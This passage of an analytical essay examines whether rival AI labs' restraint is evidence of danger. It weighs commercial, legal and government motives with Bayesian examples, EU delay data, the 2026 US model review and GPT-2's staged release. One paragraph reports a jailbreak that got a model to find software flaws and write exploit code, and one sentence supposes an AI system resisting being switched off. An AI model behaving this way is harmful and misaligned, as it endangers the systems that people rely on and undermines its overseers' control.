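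The disagreement was also smaller than it looked. Both labs held that training could continue with adequate safeguards, but they differed on whether they already had them. OpenAI resumed once it believed its safeguards were adequate. Even its partial pause had some bearing on Anthropic's February argument, because for a few weeks one of the rivals that Anthropic feared would race ahead had slowed down.

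Neither lab appears to have said publicly that the other's choice changed its own risk judgment, but their positions did move closer. The frontier companies signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining a model also resembles what OpenAI did. But Axios noted that every major lab had reported cyber incidents by August, so the two companies could have become more cautious because of what happened in their own test environments, without learning anything from each other's restraint.

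## The view that labs hold back for business reasons

OpenAI lost research time and computing power through its pauses in 2026, so commercial explanations fit them poorly. Much restraint requires less sacrifice, and some of it benefits the lab's business. A lab can save money by letting a rival go first. An established company can avoid putting its main product and reputation at risk. A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises that the model is powerful. Any of these motives could lead a lab to avoid a step it thinks is safe.

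### Letting a rival go first

The business case for waiting predates the AI industry. In *First Movers Advantages* (1988), the management scholars Montgomery and Lieberman set out what a company gains and loses by entering a market first. A pioneer may secure scarce resources before its rivals do and keep customers who would find it expensive to switch. But a later entrant can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until it is clear which technology works and whether anyone wants it. New technology may also give the latecomer a way in, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. In a later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery complained that popular writing makes first-mover advantages sound almost like a birthright.

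Much of what an AI lab saves by following a rival is the cost of failed experiments. The leader has to pay for its unsuccessful training runs. Once it sells a working model, its rivals know that such a model can be built and can see what customers use it for.

If every lab would rather be second, all of them may wait. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, modelled two identical firms deciding when to enter a growing market, where innovating and imitating cost different amounts. The firms sometimes race to be first and sometimes fight a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to move even though both could enter and neither has seen any sign of danger. A war of attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain.

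Adding this motive to the earlier four-lab example shows how much it matters. Three labs with 75 percent accurate tests have held back, and the fourth has a "safe" result. Let q be the chance that a rival is only waiting for someone else to go first, and so holds back whatever its test shows. Otherwise it follows its test. The likelihood ratio of its restraint is then

L = (q + 0.75(1 − q)) / (q + 0.25(1 − q))

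If q is zero, the ratio is 3 and the fourth lab should put the probability of danger at 90 percent, as before. If q is 50 percent, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the probability to 48 percent. These figures assume that each rival decides separately whether to wait. But rivals in a war of attrition face the same uncertain market, so they may well all wait together. If there is a 50 percent chance that all three are waiting, and otherwise none is, the probability of danger is only 32 percent, not far above the fourth lab's estimate of 25 percent based on its own test alone.

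### Microsoft as a deliberate second

Microsoft has said publicly, as companies rarely do, that it waits for others to go first. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told CNBC that the strategy was "to really play a very tight second" because frontier models need so much capital. OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* reports his reasoning that it is cheaper to give a specific answer after waiting three or six months for frontier labs to go first. Building the best model in the world first would be "very, very expensive" and would duplicate work unnecessarily, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models*.

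Microsoft could wait because it had funded OpenAI early and secured exclusive rights to its models. It also owned many Nvidia processors, the chips that labs use for training. An outsider counting chips would have thought Microsoft could build a frontier model, and might have taken its failure to do so as a sign of caution.

Microsoft has since changed its aim. By June 2026 it was hurrying to build its own frontier models, and Suleyman told Semafor that its models matched the state of the art of a few months earlier. In August Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). In October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which had just finished pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, reported that Suleyman told staff the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol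 and took a quarter as much computing power to train (*微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*, 2026).

These results still look much like those of a fast follower. When Suleyman made the comparison, OpenAI had been selling the newer GPT-6 Astra for more than a month. Microsoft may have needed less computing power because it had better methods, because it came second, or both. In November it launched seven models and marketed them largely on price. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), one of them, MAI Code 2, offers 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price. But in the same announcement, Microsoft AI describes its mission as building "the very best models in the world", which suggests that it does not plan to come second.

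Abhijith M B (2026) reported in *Really, really nervous* that Suleyman was alarmed by AI that improves AI, even as Microsoft raced to the frontier. In 2025, Microsoft had stayed behind the frontier and given cost as the reason. Its distance from the frontier was a poor guide to how worried its leaders were.

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, in which a lab trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Semafor credits this method with letting Chinese firms such as DeepSeek produce free, open-source versions of American frontier models. Suleyman said he would not allow distillation at Microsoft.

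Distillation gives both the leading lab and its followers a business reason to hold back. A follower has nothing to copy until the leader gives customers access. The leader may keep its best model private or offer it only to trusted partners, to avoid helping competitors catch up. To outsiders, such a limited release would look the same as one meant to prevent misuse.

After one lab releases a model, a rival that held back out of fear may continue to do so, but a rival that was only waiting for someone else to go first is likely to follow. The first release then leads to several similar models, some perhaps with weaker safeguards. So although a follower's restraint is not evidence about danger, the first lab has to include the follower's likely response when it estimates the value of going ahead.

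### Protecting an existing business

Google's position in 2022 was almost the opposite of Microsoft's in 2025. It had the technology early and a large business to lose. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it did not offer as a general product in 2021 or 2022.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a Google staff meeting soon afterwards, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had long had LaMDA. Entrepreneur reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". According to Gizmodo, Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, worried that mistakes could taint the company, while smaller firms had little to lose. Both articles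 rely on CNBC's account of the meeting.

Google also had to consider its search engine. Some in the industry were already arguing that chatbots could replace it because they answer a question directly instead of pointing to a page that might, as 9to5Google (2022) noted. Google earned most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results. Unlike a startup with no search engine, it had to worry that a chatbot might make people search less and would sometimes get things wrong under Google's name, so it had little reason to hurry to release one.

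In early February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, based on LaMDA. Mollman (2023) reported that Bard's demonstration had been "demoralizing" and that employees were pressing Pichai to explain the plan.

A company can turn an existing model into a product in ten weeks, but it can hardly make a dangerous one safe in that time. The obvious conclusion is that Google's view of the danger had not changed much, while waiting had become much worse for its business. If so, Google had kept LaMDA off the market mostly because it lacked competition.

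But a company sincerely worried about the public might have reversed course just as fast. Once anyone could use ChatGPT, Google could no longer keep chatbots from the public by withholding its own. It had also seen a rival's chatbot in wide use for two months without any disaster, which was a good reason to lower its estimate of the danger.

The executives' December statements are better evidence. ChatGPT was already public, so withholding LaMDA no longer did much to protect anyone outside Google. The executives still wanted to wait, citing the company's reputation. They were talking to their own staff, who would probably have preferred to hear that Google was holding back for the good of the world.

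Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had worked at Google for a decade, took a kinder view. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that when he left in May 2023, he told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. In Hinton's account, Google had taken care not to release something that might cause harm until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and threatened Google's main business. He had no obvious reason to flatter Google, since he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He also didn't blame Google for joining the race. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, by Brown, quotes him as saying that under capitalism "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft".

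In late 2025 Hinton gave a more commercial explanation, saying in an interview that Google had been cautious to protect its reputation. The Daily Star summarises the interview in *Google will surpass OpenAI in AI race*. TechStory links this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within hours of its launch in 2016. It also quotes Pichai's explanation that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time". Bard's poor demonstration gives Pichai's explanation some support.

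Hinton's two accounts can both be true. A company that expects to be blamed for a harm has a selfish reason to prevent it, so in such cases concern for its reputation and concern for the public would often lead to the same decision. Google's restraint was evidence that it expected LaMDA to make embarrassing mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how it judged the risk of harms that nobody would trace back to Google.

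Google also became more tolerant of mistakes as competition grew. Its head of search, Liz Reid, later told staff that the company would not hold back AI features over "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

OpenAI nearly kept its own chatbot, ChatGPT, from the public. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that staff were unimpressed by ChatGPT and that in autumn 2022 the company decided to shelve it and work on more specialised products. OpenAI reversed the decision in November, after those products failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off an AI boom. So for part of that autumn, two leading labs each had a chatbot they were not releasing. An observer who took this as two independent judgments that chatbots were dangerous would have been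 wrong about OpenAI and at most partly right about Google.

### Restraint as advertisement

A lab can gain publicity by announcing its restraint, though Google gained none by quietly keeping LaMDA back. If a lab says a model is too dangerous to release, customers and investors learn that it has built something remarkable, and it can still sell the model later. Announcements such as OpenAI's about GPT-2 in 2019 or Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview easily raise the suspicion that the lab is seeking publicity. A cynic would say that a lab with an impressive model will announce its restraint whether or not it is worried, so rivals should ignore such announcements.

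One reply is that a warning can be true even if it also serves as advertising. A carmaker advertises a car's top speed to sell it, and the car may really be that fast. A lab also takes a risk by exaggerating if partners with early access can test the claim, or if it must later sell the model to people who remember the warning.

But this reply is of little use to a rival with a model of the same ability. The rival learns from a truthful advertisement that the other lab's model is powerful, which it could have guessed from its own. It needs to know whether releasing such a model would do more harm than good. Suppose a worried lab with a powerful model has a 90 percent chance of announcing that the model is dangerous, and an unworried lab has a 60 percent chance of doing so for the publicity. The announcement is then some evidence of worry, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, half that of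 one honest test result in the four-lab example.

An announcement may even make matters worse by showing weaker labs that the ability is within reach, which could encourage them to pursue it. A lab that feared a race would have some reason to keep quiet, though it might also feel obliged to warn people.

Advertising best explains restraint that is public, brief and cheap. It does not explain a pause that nobody outside the lab can see, such as OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which was invisible to outsiders until the company disclosed it. A lab can also get this kind of publicity without holding anything back. Suleyman's remarks about AI improving AI attracted attention while Microsoft continued to launch products. Publicity alone is a less convincing explanation when a lab gives up months of sales, because a warning would have cost far less.

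### A lab that ranked its own motives

Rivals would have to guess less if labs said which of their motives mattered most. In March 2023 a senior figure at OpenAI did so for the company's decision to keep the details of GPT-4 secret. OpenAI released the model, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the model's abilities at length, leaves out its size, its architecture, the hardware and computing power used for training, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the data. The report gives two reasons in a single phrase, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

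The day after the launch, The Verge published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders. He called both reasons, competition and safety, self-evident. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever expected this to change because it would at some point be easy for anyone who wished to do great harm with such models to do so.

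The ranking is believable partly because it was unflattering to OpenAI. The company had begun as a nonprofit that promised to collaborate freely with others, and critics were already mocking its name, so safety would have been a more respectable reason to give. Still, the ranking was one executive's view and may have omitted another motive. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, suggests that OpenAI may also have feared legal liability over copyrighted training data. When Vincent raised that possibility, Sutskever said that OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine a model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

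Secrecy also had drawbacks for safety. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not easily tell where the model was safe to use without knowing what was in its training data. Sutskever agreed there was "merit" in the argument that having more people study a model helps in developing safeguards. OpenAI promised in its report to show further technical details to outsiders who could advise on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

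Sutskever had predicted that the ranking would change, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it did. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a May 2024 entry in an index of labs' openness, gave GPT-4 a score of zero for disclosing the size of its training data and justified the score by quoting the same sentence from the 2023 report. Because that sentence names two motives without weighing them, it could remain in use for years even as their importance changed.

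Sutskever had also predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released strong open models, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. VICE reported that he also said not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the top priority. Competition, the main reason for secrecy in 2023, now seemed to be a reason for more openness.

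If Sutskever's ranking was right, competition alone was probably enough to make OpenAI keep the details of GPT-4 secret. OpenAI would have done so even if it had thought that publishing them was harmless, so a rival could infer almost nothing about danger from the secrecy. That holds even if the safety concern was sincere. The rival could learn more from Sutskever's explanation, which named the harm he expected and made clear that he did not think models had reached that point yet.

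## The view that labs hold back because of law and government pressure

A lab that is eager to sell a model and believes it is safe may still hold it back because selling it might be illegal, or because a government has asked the lab to wait.

Most cases of labs holding back for legal reasons involve three European Union laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, and the text and images used to train models contain a lot of it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platform companies, such as Apple and Google, to let competitors connect to their products. The AI Act adds AI-specific duties, including risk assessments for the most capable models. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists these as the laws that companies cite most often when a product reaches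 Europe late.

A lab may delay a launch even if it thinks it is probably complying with the law. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue under the GDPR and 10 percent under the DMA. Suppose a lab sees a 10 percent chance that a regulator will object to a launch, at a cost of €1 billion. If three months of talks with the regulator would remove that risk and cost €50 million in lost sales, waiting would cost half as much as the expected penalty of €100 million. This calculation doesn't depend on the lab's tests of the model. Regulators have intervened before, as when Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023.

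### Products that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven percent of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection. They attribute nine others mainly to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product, and they do not list danger among the causes.

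The best-known cases include several consumer products:

| Product | Rule at issue | Delay after the US launch | What differed at the EU launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard (2023) | GDPR | Almost 4 months | Clearer information and more user controls |
| Meta AI, an assistant | GDPR | About 18 months | Text chat only, with no training on EU users' data |
| Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 (2024) | GDPR | No licence for EU developers | No EU launch |
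| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024) | DMA | About 5 months | More languages |
| OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode (2024) | None named | About 4 weeks | No major change announced |
| OpenAI's Sora, a video generator (2024) | None named | Under 3 months | No major change announced |

Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns, according to CEPA, a think tank. The commission, which oversees Google's handling of data in the EU, said Google had not shown it an assessment of the chatbot's effects on privacy. When Bard did launch, Google agreed to report back after three months. People in the UK had been using Bard since March, under a data protection law almost identical to the EU's.

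Meta wanted to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in May 2024 it sent more than two billion notifications about the plan, according to CEPA. In June the Irish regulator asked it to wait. Meta then said it could not launch its assistant in Europe, because the assistant would be second-rate without local data. A month later it said its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, would not be available in the EU either, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. European developers could still download the text-only versions.

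Apple argued that the DMA could force it to open its new features to competitors in ways that would weaken users' privacy and security. This objection did not concern how its AI might behave. Apple offered Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU from October 2024, because the DMA's rules for Apple covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs.

OpenAI was vaguer about its two products. Some observers suspected that Advanced Voice Mode conflicted with the AI Act's limits on systems that infer people's emotions, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Fortune (2025) attributed Sora's absence to European law. Limited capacity may also have contributed, since demand at launch was so high that OpenAI suspended new sign-ups.

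### What Europe lacked in 2026

Legal delays have become rarer. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that no publicly released model came late to the EU in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that companies have become better at compliance and that regulators have explained how data protection law applies to language models.

Apple, which is not in that dataset, is an exception. In June 2026 it said it would not bring its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU. It again blamed the DMA and said regulators had rejected all its proposals, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026). Apple gave no launch date. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) noted that users in China would also have to wait.

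Europe's larger gap was in access to models that labs gave only to selected partners, such as Claude Mythos. In September, Euronews reported that the EU had gained access to one such model after a three-month wait (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The GovAI researchers think American national security concerns may now keep more frontier AI from Europe than European regulation does. In October, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the unpublished American rules for reviewing new models allow labs to share them with foreign governments.

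The AI Act may yet cause delays of its own. The study found no strong evidence that it had done so by May 2026, but the EU could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August.

### Why a regional gap says little about catastrophe

A lab that thought a model could cause a catastrophe would gain little by withholding it only from Europe, because a customer in Ohio could still use it to help attack a bank's network in Frankfurt. So when a lab keeps a model out of Europe while selling it elsewhere, the reason is almost certainly law or commercial bargaining.

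*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that the web app offering Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the United States. But developers in both places could build the model into their own software from the same day, so the app's delay was not due to a belief that Europeans shouldn't have the model.

An observer who looks only at Europe can get the direction of the evidence wrong. In the four-lab example, where labs simply follow their tests, restraint multiplies the odds of danger by 3. Starting from even odds, an observer who noticed only that a model was missing from Europe would put the probability of danger at 75 percent. But the lab has released the model in the United States, which multiplies the odds by 1/3, so the correct probability is 25 percent if the lab would have skipped Europe equally often with either test result. Competition makes a real release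 weaker evidence of safety than in this example, but the release is still not evidence of danger.

A regional gap could be informative in one way. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A lab with a worrying test result might prefer to avoid a market where a regulator can demand to see it. If such a lab would skip the EU 30 percent of the time, and a lab with a reassuring result would skip it 20 percent of the time, the gap would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a worrying result. Nothing in the record up to May 2026 suggests that this has happened, but the EU's new enforcement powers make it more plausible.

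### Withholding products to put pressure on regulators

Companies can also withhold products to make strict rules unpopular. In September 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the heads of several European companies signed an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on AI unless it made its rules clearer and more consistent. That month Meta released Llama 3.2 under a licence that excluded EU developers from the multimodal versions.

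Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called Apple's 2024 decision a stunning admission that its AI would shut out competitors where Apple was already dominant. The European Commission said companies like Apple were welcome to offer their services if they followed the rules. When Apple called for the DMA's repeal in 2025, the Commission said it had no intention of doing so and complained that Apple had contested every part of the law.

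Some of the delays ended in ways that support the officials' suspicion. Meta eventually launched its assistant without the European data it had said it needed, and Apple Intelligence came to European iPhones with the DMA still in force. But by then both companies had had time to find out what regulators would accept. The EU had a higher rate of delays than the UK, which the GovAI researchers attribute to the EU enforcing similar data protection laws more aggressively and clarifying them more slowly. That explanation fits companies being unsure of the rules better than it fits a bluff. However, the researchers identified causes from public sources, which include the companies' own explanations, and a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame the rules for its delays.

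A rival trying to estimate danger doesn't need to settle this dispute. Whether Meta feared a fine or wanted to change the law, it would have been just as likely to keep its models out of Europe if it had thought they were harmless.

### The American review of new models

In 2026, the US government began to hold models back because of what they could do. In May, President Trump dropped a draft policy, reportedly because he feared it would handicap American labs against Chinese ones. The draft would have asked labs to share models up to 90 days before release, and the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

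The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, labs can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order says it authorises no mandatory licensing. It gave officials 60 days to set this up, but within ten days the government had intervened by other means.

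Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

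The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the dispute to a report by Amazon researchers who got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

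On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, each approved by the government. OpenAI had known that it might have to stagger the release but had not expected limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback. Its executives said that they could not share how the White House decided and that the promised voluntary framework did not exist yet.

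OpenAI accepted the limits reluctantly, as the quickest route to a general release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. In public, OpenAI said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The general release followed on 9 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reported that by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had run more tests and the Commerce Department had given its approval.

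Officials settled the framework in August, but the text was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Sources briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models, which users cannot download, and does not clearly define which of them count as state of the art (*Scoop*, 2026). Conner called the result a de facto licensing system.

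This makes later delays harder to interpret. A lab that takes part may hold a finished model back for a month even if every test goes well. According to Axios, the framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review, so a rival can no longer assume that a lab restricts its staff because of its own fears. OpenAI's August restrictions on internal work with Astra came three days after that briefing, though OpenAI attributed them to its own framework.

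### Whose judgment the restraint reveals

A European privacy regulator can delay a model without judging whether it could cause a catastrophe. The American government, however, intervened in June because it thought the models might be dangerous. OpenAI's restraint therefore mostly reflected the government's judgment of the risk. OpenAI would probably have complied whatever its own tests showed, so its compliance revealed almost nothing about the results.

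OpenAI published its own assessment in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which says that Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI expected "substantial benefit" for defenders. The announcement also says that tests cannot capture every way of using a model, and gives this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI's own caution may explain why it was ready to release the model in stages, but the limit of about 20 approved companies came from the government.

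Sol's role in the Hugging Face breach in July suggests that the government had reason to worry, but limiting the number of customers could not have prevented a breach that began inside OpenAI.

A rival's trust in the government's judgment should depend on what the government knew. Its agencies may hold classified information about attackers that no lab has, and OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with officials for a month. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The dispute over Fable 5 gives less reason to trust the government's judgment. If Anthropic's account is right, the government withdrew a model over something that much weaker models could do. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both its old and its new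 safeguards extraordinarily strong, which would mean that parts of the government disagreed about them.

The government may also have had motives besides preventing harm. Its directive to Anthropic applied only to foreign nationals, although a model too dangerous for public use would also be dangerous if Americans used it. Officials may have worried mainly about foreign governments obtaining the model. Or they may have used export controls because those were the quickest legal power available, in which case the directive's wording is weak evidence of what they feared.

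Whatever its motives, the government made both decisions, so a third lab shouldn't count Anthropic's and OpenAI's restraint as two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the government intervenes 80 percent of the time when models of this class are dangerous and 40 percent of the time when they are safe. If it applied one general view to both labs, their restraint together doubles the odds of danger, and a lab that started at even odds should raise its estimated probability of danger to 67 percent. Counting each lab separately would wrongly raise it to 80 percent. The third lab should also revise its estimate when the restrictions end. The government allowed the general release of GPT-5.6 after 13 days, and its approval is evidence of safety from the same source as the earlier evidence of danger. But that evidence concerns the modified model and its safeguards, so it is less reassuring for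 a lab with weaker safeguards.

The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". A lab whose rival is waiting on a review could therefore ask officials what they found. It would learn far more from an answer than it could infer from the delay.

### The request about cryptography

In December the government's concern extended to research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two labs to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat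 to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

If the labs had said nothing, a rival could not have told whether they agreed with the NSA or were just obeying it. Their statement makes it clearer that they considered the findings sensitive. The NSA's request is harder to interpret. The agency protects American codes but also breaks foreign ones, so it might want a weakness kept secret because it is dangerous, useful, or both. As with GPT-5.6, the pressure on both labs came from one agency's request.

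The labs' decision not to announce a pause doesn't show that they thought further research was safe. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for disclosing weaknesses carefully but against slowing the research, because people in other countries or at other labs may make the same discoveries. A lab that agreed with her would continue the research even if its findings alarmed it.

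## Restraint that concerns fraud and fakes, not catastrophe

By April 2024, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each built a system that could imitate a person's voice from a recording of 15 seconds or less, and none of them had released it to the public. If a fourth lab had built a similar system and its own test had suggested that release was safe, it should still have put the probability of danger at 90 percent, by the arithmetic of the four-lab example. But the danger was that scammers would use cloned voices to impersonate people. Even if the three decisions were sincere, a lab would have learned nothing from them about whether advanced AI might escape human control.

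A specific harm that people do with a model, such as voice fraud, can be called narrow misuse, to set it apart from a model escaping control. Labs have held back several well-known systems because of it:

| System | Announced | What worried the lab | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Malicious uses such as fake news and spam | Free to download since November 2019 |
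| Imagen, pictures (Google) | May 2022 | Misuse, and stereotypes learned from web data | On sale from 2023, since replaced by newer models |
| VALL-E, voices (Microsoft) | January 2023 | Impersonation, fooling voice identification | No known public release |
| Voicebox, voices (Meta) | June 2023 | Misuse, not specified | No known public release |
| Voice Engine, voices (OpenAI) | March 2024 | Impersonation, especially in an election year | Cloning for approved customers, with recorded consent |
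| VASA-1, talking faces (Microsoft) | April 2024 | Impersonation | No known public release |

### Why the evidence doesn't carry over

Suppose a lab holds a model back 90 percent of the time when the risk of fraud is high and 10 percent of the time when it is low. Its restraint then multiplies the odds of a high fraud risk by 9. The effect on the odds of catastrophe depends on whether the two dangers tend to occur together. Let a be the chance that a model poses a high fraud risk if it could also cause a catastrophe, and b the chance if it could not. For catastrophe, the likelihood ratio of the lab's restraint is

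L = (0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)) / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

If a and b are equal, the ratio is 1. If a is 80 percent and b is 60 percent, it is about 1.3. So even restraint that is very strong evidence about fraud is at best weak evidence about catastrophe, unless the two dangers are closely linked.

For a voice cloner, a and b should be about equal. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes Voice Engine as a small model, and its ability to copy an accent has no obvious bearing on whether another system would resist being switched off. But the abilities that make a general language model useful for fraud may also make it harder to control. Restraint over such a model can therefore be slight evidence about catastrophic risk, even when the lab mentions only fraud and fakes.

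Sometimes a lab doesn't say which harm it fears. When Meta withheld Voicebox, it mentioned only "potential risks of misuse", and The Independent noted that it did not point to specific harms. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), the company released a paper detailing its approach and describing a classifier that could tell real speech from Voicebox's output. The classifier suggests that Meta was worried about fakes, and it would hardly have explained how to build the system if it thought the technology itself was too dangerous to exist. Google and Microsoft also published papers on the systems they withheld. All three seem to have worried much more about giving strangers a convenient tool than about other experts learning the method.

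### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious applications, and would release a much smaller one instead. That August, MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

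The small version had 8 percent as many parameters as the full model. In May, OpenAI replaced its policy of withholding the full model with what it called a staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions while outside researchers studied the largest. It released a version about a quarter of full size, then one half of full size in August. OpenAI then expected to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size version could change the plan.

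By November the findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the half-size version 6.72 and the quarter-size version 6.07. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it released the full model.

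The survey had made OpenAI more inclined to release, because the last step up in size added so little credibility. An observer would hope to see this from a lab that is really weighing the risk it named. The propaganda results were a reason not to release, but OpenAI released the model anyway, so it apparently gave more weight to how little the risk increased and to the lack of observed abuse. That lack of abuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public did not have the full model during those nine months and had the nearly as convincing half-size version for less than three. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

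The last few months of delay in GPT-2's staged release are harder to read as fear. Other groups had released larger language models since August, so anyone who wanted a stronger text generator could already get one. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, which it hoped would help developers of more powerful models later. It expected the problems of large models to grow. Part of the delay was therefore meant to help with future models, and a rival that attributed all of it to worry about GPT-2 would have overestimated that worry.

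### When other companies released similar tools

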